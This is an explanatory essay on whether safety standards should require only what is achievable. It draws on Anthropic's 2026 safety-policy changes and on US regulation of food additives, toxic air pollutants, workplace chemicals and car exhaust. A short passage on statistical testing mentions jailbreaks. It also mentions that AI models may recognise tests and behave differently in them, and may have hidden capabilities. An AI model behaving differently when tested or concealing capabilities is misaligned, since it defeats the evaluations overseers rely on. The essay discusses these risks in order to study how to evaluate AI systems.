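# Designing AI safety standards that real systems can meet

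## What a safety standard asks for, and three ways it can be out of reach

A safety standard is a rule about how safe a product, a plant or a piece of software has to be, and how its maker must show that it is. Governments and industries have long written such rules, and since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI systems have written some for themselves. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic, one of these companies and the developer of the Claude models, withdrew safety requirements that it judged it could not meet alone. Anthropic (2026) wrote that stronger safeguards for more capable models "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action". The decision raises the question of whether a standard, for AI or anything else, should require only what somebody can deliver, or whether it can be useful to require more.

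The problem continued even at Anthropic after the rewrite. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development. The question is also much older than AI. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller, in *The Morality of Law*, listed requiring the impossible as one of eight ways to fail to make law. He also distinguished a morality of duty, the minimum that an ordered society needs, from a morality of aspiration, which starts from the best that people can achieve. An aspirational standard turns an aspiration into a duty, because it bases its requirements on how safe things ought to be, whether or not anyone can yet comply.

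### The parts of a standard

Suppose a country's parliament passes a rule for chatbots that advise patients on doses of medicine. From 1 January 2029, such a chatbot may recommend a wrong dose in at most one conversation in 1,000. The developer has to show this with 3,000 test conversations, using questions that the medicines agency draws at random from those real patients have asked. Pharmacists at the agency mark the answers. A chatbot that gets even one wrong stays off the market until it passes.

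The criterion, meaning the condition that a system or its developer must satisfy, is the limit of one in 1,000. The 3,000 conversations are the evidence that the agency accepts, its pharmacists are the judges, the deadline is January 2029, and the penalty for failing is exclusion from the market. Changing any of these other parts changes the standard, even if the wording of the criterion stays the same. For example, meeting the limit would mean little if developers could pick the test questions. If the penalty were only a small fine, developers could pay it instead of meeting the limit.

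One of Anthropic's own targets shows why it matters who judges a standard and what happens if it isn't met. In February 2026 the company set a goal of finding jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its safeguards) at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to find them. The goal covered the filters against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives the evidence required, a report comparing the two sets of findings, and the deadline, 1 January 2027. Anthropic declared the goal complete on 6 October 2026. The criterion, the evidence and the deadline were all fairly definite, but Anthropic was also the judge, and failure would have brought little beyond embarrassment. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that goals of this kind are not hard commitments and that the company is in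 effect assessing itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes bringing in other judges through legislation built on testing, auditing and evaluators who work inside AI companies.

A standard also needs a way to identify the systems it covers. This is easy for advice on doses but hard for general-purpose AI. Companies and some laws rely there on capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which stronger safeguards are required. Anthropic found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected because its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed one.

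### Attainable, demonstrable, affordable

People who call a standard impossible may mean that a criterion in it is not technically attainable, not demonstrable, or not practicable. A criterion is technically attainable if some system satisfies it now, or if engineers can build one that does by the deadline. It is demonstrable if available tests or arguments can show that a system satisfies it. It is practicable if people can meet it without giving up the activity it regulates.

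If the chatbot rule were tightened to one wrong dose in a billion conversations, some developer might build a chatbot that good, but no test of a practical size could tell it from one that errs a thousand times as often. The criterion would be attainable but not demonstrable. Anthropic had a milder form of this problem with the first version of its policy, which called for tests with a safety margin wide enough to cover scaling a model up sixfold. In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) conceded that current techniques could not predict that margin with confidence, and that in one domain it had used rough predictions instead.

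The reverse also happens. After 1970, the United States adopted car exhaust limits that a laboratory could check but no existing car could meet.

A standard can also be too expensive to meet. If a developer had a pharmacist approve every answer before the patient saw it, the chatbot would probably meet the limit, and the same test as before could show that it did, but few developers would offer a chatbot at that price. Affordability also depends on competitors, since a company that bears an expense alone may lose customers to companies that don't. This was most of Anthropic's complaint, but the company also cited a report on protecting AI models from theft, in which the research organisation RAND judged its own highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, "currently not possible". Binding every competitor to the same rule would not remove that technical obstacle.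 The remedy therefore depends on the problem. Research and a later deadline can help when nobody can build what the standard requires, better tests when nobody can show that they meet it, and a subsidy or an industry-wide rule when no company can afford it alone.

### Where the criterion comes from

Parliament could have banned the chatbot from ever recommending a wrong dose. A zero-risk standard like this is attractive because nobody has to defend a particular number of injuries as acceptable. *Defending Overstatement* (Giovinazzo, 2006) examines the difficulties of such a standard in the US Clean Air Act. The Act directs the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set limits for common air pollutants that protect public health "with an adequate margin of safety", and the agency may not consider the cost of compliance. This works for a pollutant with a threshold, a concentration below which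 it harms nobody. Most of these pollutants have no clear threshold, as Congress knew by 1977. Their only harmless level is zero, or whatever occurs in nature, and reaching it would mean stopping all driving and closing the power plants and factories. The EPA has not required this, and in 1997 it set the limit for ozone at 0.08 parts per million, averaged over eight hours.

Industry groups challenged the new limits, and in 2001 the Supreme Court unanimously confirmed that the agency must ignore cost. Justice Breyer, who agreed with the result, tried to explain how an agency could ignore cost and still set a limit above zero. Breyer wrote that safe does not mean risk-free, and that people call football equipment safe at a level of risk they would never accept in drinking water. Giovinazzo replies that people accept some risk from the air only because removing it would cost them something, so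 Breyer's appeal to context implicitly takes cost into account. Giovinazzo's logic seems right. If nothing may be weighed against health, even a trivial harm counts against any limit above zero. A regulator with a zero-risk criterion will therefore usually use some other number, and may not be free to admit it.

A numerical risk limit makes that number explicit. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks at work, classes risks as unacceptable, tolerable or broadly acceptable. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* traces this scheme to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations. ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", the level to which an operator must reduce a risk in the tolerable region. HSE takes the meaning of that phrase from a court case about whether a mine owner had to secure the roof and sides of an underground road. The court decided the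 question by weighing the risk against the measures necessary to eliminate it. The ALARP criterion therefore explicitly includes affordability, which the Clean Air Act excludes.

A comparative standard measures a system against a reference. For example, the chatbot might have to err no more often than pharmacists who answer the same questions by telephone. Somebody then has to find out how often pharmacists err and decide whether to use the average pharmacist, the best one, or one at the end of a night shift. For many patients the realistic alternative may be no advice at all, which would be a very lenient reference. Companies can also serve as references for one another. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards where there is strong evidence that they are more effective, provided the cost is comparable.

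Parliament could instead require the best available technology, so that every chatbot has to be about as accurate as the best one on sale. This criterion is technically attainable because a chatbot on sale already meets it, and at least one company has found it affordable. But the best chatbot on sale may still be dangerous. The criterion also gives the leading developer no reason to improve its chatbot, and perhaps discourages it from doing so.

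Finally, a process standard prescribes how developers build and check a system, but not how well it must perform. Developers of dosing chatbots might have to test each new version, keep records of complaints and have a pharmacist review them every month. An inspector can verify all of this from documents. Similarly, an outside party checks every year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, while outside review of the company's conclusions about risk is compulsory only in narrow circumstances. But a developer can follow every step and still produce a chatbot that gives wrong doses.

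### How much testing a number needs

The chatbot rule pairs a limit of one in 1,000 with 3,000 test conversations, and the pairing is no accident. Call the true chance of a wrong dose in a single conversation p. Suppose that the n test conversations are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. The chance that one conversation goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that all n go well is (1 − p)^n. A test without failures is compatible with many values of p, but the larger p is, the luckier the developer must have been. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

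(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. Hence np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons who were reporting operations with no deaths or complications to use this rule, which they credit to the statistician Hanley. They recommend it for n above 30. At n = 30 the approximation gives 10%, close to the 9.5% from the exact equation.

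Suppose the pharmacists mark 300 conversations and find no wrong dose. The upper bound on the rate of wrong doses is then 3/300, or 1%. A chatbot that gives a wrong dose to one patient in a hundred would pass this test about one time in twenty. To support a limit of one in 1,000, the agency needs about 3,000 conversations with no wrong dose. At five minutes each, marking them takes 250 hours, which an agency can manage. A limit of one in a billion would require three billion conversations and 250 million hours of marking.

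The test is also stricter on developers than the criterion itself. A chatbot whose true error rate is exactly one in 1,000 satisfies the criterion but has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 conversations without a mistake. A developer who wants a 95% chance of passing needs an error rate of about one in 58,000, so the evidence clause makes the standard almost sixty times stricter. Parliament could relax the test by allowing one mistake in about 4,740 conversations, which gives the same upper bound.

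All of this assumes that the test conversations resemble the ones the chatbot will have in use, because p is an average over a particular mix of questions. An adversary changes that mix. Suppose one phrasing in a million makes the chatbot recommend a lethal dose. A random sample of 3,000 conversations will miss it more than 99% of the time, and ordinary patients will hardly ever come across it. But someone who wants the lethal dose will try variations until one works, then use it again and perhaps publish it. From then on, the failure rate in conversations that use that phrasing is close to 100%.

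Developers can hire people to attack the system, but if the attacks fail, this shows only that attackers with a certain skill and amount of time did not get through. No formula extends that result to better attackers. When Anthropic set its jailbreak goal, it acknowledged that it might one day face attackers more sophisticated than those its existing methods could simulate.

The sample can also mislead without an outside adversary if an AI model recognises tests and behaves differently in them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. To assess the danger that a model might pursue harmful aims of its own, the report uses a structured argument from eight claims rather than a count of trials. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Engineers use the term "safety case"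 for a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case can draw on evidence that no count of trials includes, but somebody has to judge whether the argument holds, and that judgement has no stated error rate such as 5%.

### What may become of a standard nobody can meet

Five outcomes seem possible when a criterion is out of reach, and we can test each against the history of other industries. The first is a de facto ban, in which the standard permits an activity on paper but sets conditions nobody can meet. In that case, we would expect applications to dwindle even though the law still allows them.

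Officials may also leave a standard unenforced. Graham's *The Failure of Agency-Forcing* studied a section of the Clean Air Act that required the EPA to issue very stringent rules, within short deadlines, for every hazardous pollutant it formally listed. Graham found that these demands had led to a lack of results. An agency under such requirements has an obvious reason to keep its list short. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic described the same temptation. The company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a capability threshold, because crossing one would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause.

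Tick-box compliance is harder to detect. People record that they met a requirement without doing what it was meant to ensure. The paperwork looks the same either way, so the evidence has to come from comparing the records with what people did.

Rewriting a policy, by contrast, usually leaves a record. The ninth version of Anthropic's policy was in force by July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Williams and Freund think open revision was the company's best remaining option, better than keeping the promise to pause and falling behind, or keeping it and invoking an exception. They also worry that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

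The hopeful hypothesis is that a standard beyond current technology will lead to innovation. A technology-forcing standard deliberately requires more than present technology can do and sets a deadline, so that industry has to develop what is missing. If this works, products that meet the standard should appear around the deadline, at least partly because of the standard.

The outcomes can also occur together. Giovinazzo agrees with critics of the Clean Air Act that nobody can carry it out as written, and that the EPA, the states and industry have repeatedly missed its deadlines, but still counts the Act a success. On this account, Congress expected massive resistance and overstated its demands to commit the EPA in advance. The absolute wording determines when the EPA must act, so the agency can't use cost or uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing, but it can still compromise on the details.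 If that is correct, missed deadlines are weak evidence that an aspirational standard failed. One would also have to know what a more modest law would have achieved over the same years, which is much harder to find out.

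## Zero-risk rules for cancer-causing chemicals in the United States

Two American laws on cancer-causing chemicals allow a rough version of that comparison, because in both cases Congress first wrote a very strict rule and later replaced much of it with one regulators could carry out. A 1958 law banned food additives that cause cancer. A 1970 law required the EPA to limit hazardous air pollutants tightly enough to leave "an ample margin of safety".

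### The Delaney clause

In 1958 Congress was about to require manufacturers to show that a new food additive was safe before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could approve it. James Delaney, a congressman from New York, thought this too weak and proposed a stricter rule. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, traced his proposal to the FDA's approval of small amounts of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer, in food. Delaney wanted the door to such approvals "slammed shut and locked". The clause now named after him bars the FDA from treating an additive as safe once tests have shown that it causes cancer in people or animals, with no exception for tiny doses or useful additives. Congress passed a nearly identical clause for colourings in 1960.

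The scientific argument for zero-risk rules was that nobody knew how to find a safe dose of a carcinogen. Arthur Flemming, the cabinet secretary responsible for the FDA, told Congress this in 1960 and promised that the agency would come back if science ever provided a basis for more discretion (Merrill, 1988, *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause*).

At first the clause caused little trouble. Companies developing a new additive could usually find a substance that didn't cause tumours in rats, and the FDA rarely received petitions for known carcinogens. Merrill, who was the agency's chief counsel in the mid-1970s, counted only four times that it relied on the clause to keep a substance out of food. The clause's supporters seem to have expected it to have little effect. In 1957 W.C. Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, who favoured a ban, could name only four direct additives, eight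 colourings and three classes of contaminants as suspected carcinogens.

The same words became much stricter as laboratories improved. Until 1955 chemists usually reported a pesticide residue below 0.05 parts per million as zero. In a 1980–82 survey the FDA found residues of 60 chemicals in 120 foods, and Merrill calculates that the methods of 1955 would probably have missed 39 of the 60. Toxicologists were also testing more chemicals, in more sensitive experiments, and finding more carcinogens. Suppose that a plastic bottle sheds a few billionths of a gram of some chemical into each litre of juice. A laboratory in 1958 would have found nothing. If a laboratory detects the chemical twenty years later, and another finds that large doses give mice tumours, the bottle faces legal trouble even though the juice has not changed.

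Researchers also found natural carcinogens in ordinary food, such as the aflatoxins that mould produces on peanuts and corn. The epidemiologists Richard Doll and Richard Peto attributed nearly a third of all cancers to diet, but at most 1% to chemical additives, including pesticides.

FDA officials began to look for ways around the clause. When industrial chemicals called PCBs turned up in fish, the agency reasoned that they could not be food additives because they served no purpose in food. Its most elaborate solution concerned drugs that make cattle grow faster. In 1962 Congress had allowed carcinogenic drugs of this kind as long as the FDA's chosen test found no residue in the meat, so a less sensitive test made a drug easier to approve. In 1973 the agency proposed using animal experiments to estimate the residue that would give a consumer a lifetime cancer risk of one in 100 million (later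 one in a million). The drug's maker would have to supply a test that could detect that much, and residues too small for the test would not count. The FDA was in effect applying a numerical risk limit under a law that appeared to require zero risk, much as one would expect from Giovinazzo's argument about clean air.

None of these devices worked for saccharin. People had used the sweetener since the early 1900s, and it was valuable to diabetics. Then a Canadian government study found malignant tumours in male rats whose mothers had also eaten it. The estimated risk to consumers was roughly one in 10,000, far too high to count as trivial. In April 1977 the FDA proposed to ban saccharin from all foods. Consumers, doctors and soft-drink makers protested, and later that year Congress blocked the ban for two years but left the clause in force for everything else. By 1988 it had extended the moratorium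 four times. Scientists later concluded that the rats' tumours arose through a mechanism that does not operate in people, but Congress did not know that in 1977.

### Trivial risks in court

Merrill thinks the saccharin affair persuaded some FDA officials that Congress would never fix the clause and that they would have to do it themselves. In 1986 they tried to do so by approving two cosmetic dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, that had caused cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists had estimated the lifetime risk to users at no more than one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red. The FDA relied on the legal principle that trivial matters can be disregarded. The consumer group Public Citizen sued.

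In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit overturned the approvals "with some reluctance". It accepted that the risks were trivial. Eating one peanut with the permitted level of aflatoxin every 250 days carries a cancer risk of one in a million, about nine times the risk from the red dye. The judges also recognized that the clause could make products more dangerous. A manufacturer barred from using a carcinogenic dye with a risk of one in 20 million might switch to a dye that is toxic in some other way, with a risk of one in ten million, because the ordinary safety test for non-carcinogens tolerates some risk. But Congress had considered and rejected proposals to let officials permit minute amounts of carcinogens, and had expected the agency to come back to it if the science changed. The court said that this moment "may well have arrived", but that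 it could not create the exception itself.

The problems with the zero-risk rule became acute with pesticides. The EPA sets the limits for pesticide residues in food, and it could permit residues of a carcinogenic pesticide on raw crops. Those residues were also allowed in processed food unless processing concentrated them above the limit for the raw crop, in which case they counted as an additive and the Delaney clause prohibited them. If the limit for a carcinogenic pesticide on grapes were 10 parts per million, raisins with 12 parts per million would be illegal even if the risk were negligible, while raisins with 9 parts per million of a much more potent carcinogen could be legal.

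In 1988 the EPA found that four pesticides it had approved for such uses, benomyl, mancozeb, phosmet and trifluralin, caused cancer. It let the approvals stand because it judged the risk negligible. The Ninth Circuit set that decision aside in 1992 and told the agency that only Congress could change the scheme. After the Supreme Court left the ruling intact, EPA officials said that at least 32 pesticides might face a ban, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices*. William Reilly, who had led the agency, warned that farmers might replace low-risk pesticides with more harmful ones. The EPA still moved slowly. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reported in 1994 that the agency had proposed to revoke the processed-food limits for the uses named in the case but had not yet revoked the matching limits for raw food, which its own policy required it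 to do.

Congress passed the Food Quality Protection Act in 1996. *The Consequences of Consensus* (Cross, 1997) describes it as a compromise between two groups, one of them the food industry, which had long complained about the Delaney standard. The Act removed pesticide residues from the Delaney clause and applied a single criterion, a "reasonable certainty of no harm", to raw and processed food. For carcinogens, the EPA has generally read this as a lifetime risk of about one in a million. The Act was stricter than the old law in other ways. The EPA had to add up a person's exposure from food, water and the home, include an extra margin for children unless data showed it was unnecessary, and review about 9,700 existing limits within ten years. By August 2006 it had reviewed more than 99% of them and recommended revoking some 3,200. Manufacturers had already abandoned many of the uses concerned.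 The EPA still reviewed far more limits under this law than under the zero-risk rule, though the deadline probably contributed as much to this as the softer criterion.

The Delaney clause still governs other additives and colourings. According to Shaheen, the FDA banned the dye Red No. 3 from cosmetics in 1990 but left it in food, and a consumer group petitioned in 2022 for a complete ban under the clause. The FDA granted the petition in January 2025. In November 2026 it revoked permission for certain uses of methylene chloride and two other solvents in colourings. Industry had already given up these uses, which made an absolute ban easier to enforce, and the agency cited both this and the clause, according to Food Safety Magazine's *FDA Revokes Authorizations for Certain Chemicals Used in Food Color Additives* (2026).

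### The air rule and vinyl chloride

Section 112 of the 1970 Clean Air Act, the same Act that set exhaust limits no existing car could meet, covered pollutants that are especially dangerous even in small amounts. The EPA had to list each pollutant, then regulate it within about a year, with an ample margin of safety and without regard to cost. Graham found that the section's requirements were strict but produced few results.

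Regulators assumed that most carcinogens, like most of the common air pollutants, have no harmless threshold, so the only limit with any margin of safety was zero. A chemical plant has thousands of valves, pumps and seals, and some of them leak, so the section, taken literally, would have closed any industry that could not operate without a carcinogen.

Vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic, was the test case. In January 1974 the tyre and chemical company B.F. Goodrich disclosed that workers at its Louisville plant had died of a rare liver cancer. The EPA did not set an emission limit until late 1976. David Doniger, an environmental lawyer, attributed the delay to the agency's reluctance either to defy the literal meaning of the section or to shut the industry down. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace exposure, had the same evidence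 but a law that required only what was feasible. It issued a new standard before the end of 1974, cutting its limit for vinyl chloride by a factor of 500. OSHA had more reason to hurry because the workers who had died were its responsibility, but the contrast fits Doniger's explanation.

The EPA's rule required plants to use the best available controls, which still allowed some emissions. Environmentalists sued, and in a settlement the agency agreed to propose tighter limits with zero as the eventual goal. It withdrew the proposal in 1985 because of the cost and technical difficulty, and the environmentalists sued again. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit ruled that an "ample margin of safety" did not have to mean zero risk. The agency had to decide what level of risk was acceptable without considering cost, and could then consider cost and feasibility when it chose how far to reduce risk below that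 level. A few months later the same court reached the opposite result in the case of the two dyes, because the Delaney clause did not allow the judgement that the word "safety" did.

By 1981 the EPA had regulated only asbestos, beryllium, mercury and vinyl chloride under section 112 of the Clean Air Act, while 36 other chemicals were under study. By 1990 it had added benzene, arsenic and radionuclides, for a total of seven pollutants in twenty years.

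### Do strict standards produce few standards?

The policy analyst Mendeloff argued in *Does Overregulation Cause Underregulation?* (1981) that such numbers were partly a result of strict regulation. An agency that must regulate severely needs more evidence, meets more resistance and takes longer over each rule, so it writes fewer of them. It may also reasonably prefer no rule to a very expensive one. On this view, the harm done by an overly strict standard includes the deaths that milder standards for other chemicals would have prevented.

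Mendeloff's figures came mostly from OSHA. Two economists, John Morrall and Ivy Broder, had estimated the average cost of each cancer death that its standards prevented. It was $20.2 million for arsenic, $18.9 million for benzene, $4.5 million for coke oven fumes and $3.5 million for acrylonitrile, a chemical used in plastics. For asbestos, which accounted for almost 90% of the deaths the five standards were expected to prevent, it was below $200,000. Studies of the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs suggested valuing each death prevented at $200,000 to $5 million. Some steps within a standard also cost more than its average. The acrylonitrile standard lowered exposure from 20 parts per million to 2, and Mendeloff thought that the last step, from 3 to 2, cost at least twice the average for each death prevented.

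Mendeloff then compared an agency that issues one standard a year, cutting exposure by 95%, with one that issues five, each cutting exposure by 50%. Suppose that each of five chemicals kills 100 workers a year, that deaths fall in proportion to exposure, and that every halving of exposure costs $10 million. A 95% cut takes about 4.3 halvings, so it costs about $43 million and prevents 95 deaths, or about $455,000 per death. Five 50% cuts cost $50 million and prevent 250 deaths, or $200,000 per death.

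The arithmetic assumes that an agency can write five mild rules with the effort of one strict rule. Mendeloff had little evidence for this. The one supporting case was the acrylonitrile standard, which did not push exposure down to the lowest technically feasible level and was the only major OSHA rule that industry had not challenged in court. Mendeloff called the conceptual argument strong but conceded that a "much weaker empirical case" supported the claim that strictness had led to the loss of substantial health benefits. The title of the 1981 article is a question, but Mendeloff asserted the answer in the subtitle of a 1988 book, *The dilemma of toxic substance regulation: how overregulation causes underregulation at OSHA*.

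In 1978 OSHA lowered its limit for benzene on the ground that no safe level was known, so the limit should be the lowest feasible one. The Supreme Court threw out the standard in 1980, ruling that OSHA had to show that workers faced a significant risk before it could regulate a chemical. In 1981 the Court upheld OSHA's standard for cotton dust, which causes a lung disease among textile workers. It ruled that OSHA could not weigh costs against benefits when setting such a limit, because Congress had put workers' health above every consideration except feasibility. Together, the decisions meant that OSHA had to show a significant risk before it could act, and then had to set the strictest limit industry could feasibly meet. Mendeloff predicted that the cotton dust decision might make the agency more reluctant to start new standards and so leave workers worse off.

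OSHA did remain slow. Shapiro and McGarity, in *Reorienting OSHA* (1989), counted 24 health standards for particular substances in 17 years. The first twelve health standards took an average of four years and two months to write, and court challenges delayed them by about two more years. Shapiro and McGarity mainly blame a shortage of scientists, required hearings with cross-examination, and OSHA's burden of proof against companies that saved money with every month of delay. An applicant for an FDA licence, by contrast, has to prove its own case and wants a quick decision. They also note that no health and safety agency had managed rules for more than three controversial chemicals in a year, which suggests the strictness of OSHA's law was not the main obstacle.

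Politics also affected how quickly OSHA issued standards. Bingham, in *Workplace Regulation Gone Wrong*, lists 14 health standards from OSHA's first ten years, ten of them from 1977 to 1981, and only six new or updated ones from the next seven years. Bingham ran the agency under President Carter, during the productive period, so she is not a neutral source, but the dates are on record. She attributes the decline to an administration that wanted fewer rules, to lawsuits, to a shortage of staff and to reviews by the White House budget office. The dates are a problem for Mendeloff's argument, because OSHA issued standards fastest when its leaders were seeking the strictest limits that would survive a court challenge. Strictness may have slowed each rule, but determined officials could evidently make up for it. The two explanations also overlap, since Mendeloff too mentions the shortage of staff,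 and a strict standard gives a company more reason to sue.

OSHA later tried something close to Mendeloff's remedy. In January 1989 it set or tightened 376 exposure limits in a single rule, which it estimated would prevent 683 deaths a year at an annual cost of $150 per worker. The Center for Public Integrity's *After 44 years, halting progress on workplace disease* (2015) reports that industry sued over limits it found too strict, and labour over limits it found too lenient. Three years later an appeals court struck down all 376 because OSHA had not shown that the old limits left workers at significant risk. The benzene decision requires the same proof of risk for a mild limit as for a severe one, so choosing milder limits had not made them much easier to defend. By 2015 OSHA had issued 36 health standards in 44 years.

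### The repair of 1990

In 1990 Congress relieved the EPA of this burden for most hazardous air pollutants. It rewrote section 112 so that the agency could base its first standards on what well-run plants were already achieving and address the remaining risk later.

Congress listed 189 pollutants itself, which removed the EPA's incentive to keep the list short. The agency then had to sort the large emitters of these pollutants into categories, such as cement kilns or oil refineries, and write a standard for each category. For existing plants, the limit has to be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12% of the category. In categories with fewer than 30 plants, the EPA uses the best five. A new plant has to match the best similar plant in operation. The EPA sets these minimums without considering cost, but it can consider cost when deciding whether to require more.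 Existing plants normally have up to three years to comply.

In a hypothetical category of 50 plants that emit a carcinogen, the best 12% are six plants, which emit 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6 grams per tonne of product. Their average, 4 grams, is the loosest limit the EPA may set. Four of the six already comply, the other two have to cut their emissions by 1 and 2 grams, and a plant that emits 60 grams has to cut its by 93%. To set this limit, the EPA needs measurements from the plants, but not proof that 4 grams is safe or that 60 grams is dangerous.

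The EPA has to review the remaining risk within eight years. Suppose that the most exposed neighbour of the worst plant originally faced a lifetime cancer risk of 300 in a million. If risk falls in proportion to emissions, it is now 20 in a million. Any risk above one in a million obliges the agency to consider a further standard, using the old criterion of an ample margin of safety. The EPA applies this criterion under a policy it adopted in 1989, after the vinyl chloride ruling. It presumes that a risk of up to about 100 in a million is acceptable, then considers whether further reductions are worth their cost. The EPA could therefore require an affordable filter that would halve the remaining emissions, but it would probably leave the limit at 4 grams if the only further step were to close the plant.

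This criterion is technically attainable almost by definition, at least for one pollutant. When a category of plants emits several pollutants, the EPA can calculate a separate minimum standard for each, and the plants that emit the least mercury may not be the ones that emit the least hydrochloric acid. Companies objected that perhaps no real plant could meet all the limits at once, but an appeals court accepted the method in 2016.

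The EPA missed many of the new deadlines too. Even so, by the mid-2000s it had issued 96 standards covering 174 industry categories, compared with standards for seven pollutants in the previous twenty years. It estimates that national emissions of toxic air pollutants fell by 74% between 1990 and 2017. Cleaner vehicles and state rules contributed to the fall along with the 12% rule. The later risk reviews have been slower and more contentious, and courts have repeatedly had to order the agency to complete them.

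The 1990 law also lets the president exempt plants for two years at a time if the technology to meet a standard is not available and the exemption is in the interest of national security. In 2025 President Trump used this power to exempt dozens of coal-fired power stations, and then chemical plants and other facilities. Environmental groups objected that the technology existed and that some of the plants were already using it.

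## US car exhaust limits after 1970: a standard no existing car could meet

The Clean Air Act of 1970 set exhaust limits for cars that no carmaker knew how to meet. Carmakers eventually met them, five or six years late for two pollutants and eighteen years late for the third. Their eventual success is the strongest evidence against the view that a standard should require only what industry can already do.

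Earlier rules had required emission controls only once the technology was available. In the 1950s a county lawyer advised Los Angeles that it could not require exhaust devices on cars until a satisfactory one was for sale. Under such a rule, a company that never perfected a device would never have to install one. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay emission controls. The next year Senator Edmund Muskie, the chief sponsor of the new law, told the Senate that industries would have to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time", according to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006).

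### The limits and the escape hatch

*Public Law 91-604*, which Congress passed in 1970, required cars of model year 1975 to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) than the 1970 limits allowed. From model year 1976, cars also had to emit 90% less nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, than uncontrolled 1971 models. A car had to stay within the limits for five years or 50,000 miles. A manufacturer that sold cars without an EPA certificate risked a penalty of up to $10,000 per car.

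The EPA converted the percentages into limits of 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons, 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide and 0.4 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile. A car with no controls emitted about 8.7, 87 and 3.5 grams, according to the EPA decision in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973). Because 1970 models already had some controls, the first two limits were about 95% below an uncontrolled car's emissions.

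Congress let the carmakers choose the technology. It also allowed a single one-year suspension of each deadline, which one senator called a "realistic escape hatch". The EPA could grant a suspension only if it was essential to the public interest or public health, the company had tried in good faith to comply, the company had shown that effective technology was not available, and a National Academy of Sciences study had not contradicted that conclusion.

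Five manufacturers applied in the spring of 1972 for a delay to the 1975 limits. General Motors warned that production could stop completely, according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970*. William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, refused all five applications in May, although the evidence at the time favoured the companies. Only one of about 500 test cars had met the limits, and none had stayed within them for 50,000 miles.

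The EPA instead predicted a car's emissions at 50,000 miles by multiplying its emissions at 4,000 miles, when the engine is broken in, by a deterioration factor. For Ford's cars it used average factors of about 0.8, which meant that the cars would become cleaner with age. The National Academy had used 2.5. A car that emits 0.3 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles would emit 0.24 grams at 50,000 miles under the EPA's factor, well within the limit, but 0.75 grams under the Academy's, almost twice the limit. The EPA had assumed that owners would replace the catalytic converter once, but it did not explain why there should be no deterioration at all. For General Motors, it took cars without converters and calculated how clean they would be with converters tested mainly on Fords.

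The companies sued, and in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit sent the decision back to the EPA. The companies' test results suggested that the technology was not available, and the agency had not shown that its more hopeful prediction was reliable. The judges also thought an unnecessary suspension would do little harm, because 1974 cars were already much cleaner than uncontrolled ones, whereas a wrong refusal could stop an industry that supported one American job in seven. The court said that the EPA's power to shut the industry down "would undoubtedly never be exercised".

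The judges expected the agency to relax the limits at the last minute, which would hurt the company that had prepared best. If Ford had equipped its factories to meet the limits and Chrysler had not, relaxing them late would let Chrysler sell cars that were cheaper and drove better than Ford's. An early postponement would at least let both companies plan for the same limits.

### Interim limits, Honda and the catalyst

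In April 1973 Ruckelshaus granted the suspension and set interim limits. His staff now estimated, with 95% confidence, that General Motors could meet the original limits with at least 93% of its sales, Ford with 55%, American Motors and International Harvester with 26%, and Chrysler with none. Mass production was another worry, since nobody had made ten million catalytic converters in a year. The carmakers warned about this, and some converter suppliers did too, against their own financial interest, which made the warning harder to discount.

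He therefore required limits in California, about a tenth of the market, that only cars with catalysts were likely to meet. Elsewhere he set limits about half those of 1974, which he thought most models could meet without catalysts. But about 81% of all 1975 cars had catalysts. Earlier controls had worked by adjusting combustion, which somewhat reduced fuel economy and made cars run less smoothly. A catalyst cleans the exhaust after it leaves the engine, so engineers could again tune the engine for fuel economy and smooth driving. The jump in petrol prices after the 1973 oil embargo probably made this more attractive.

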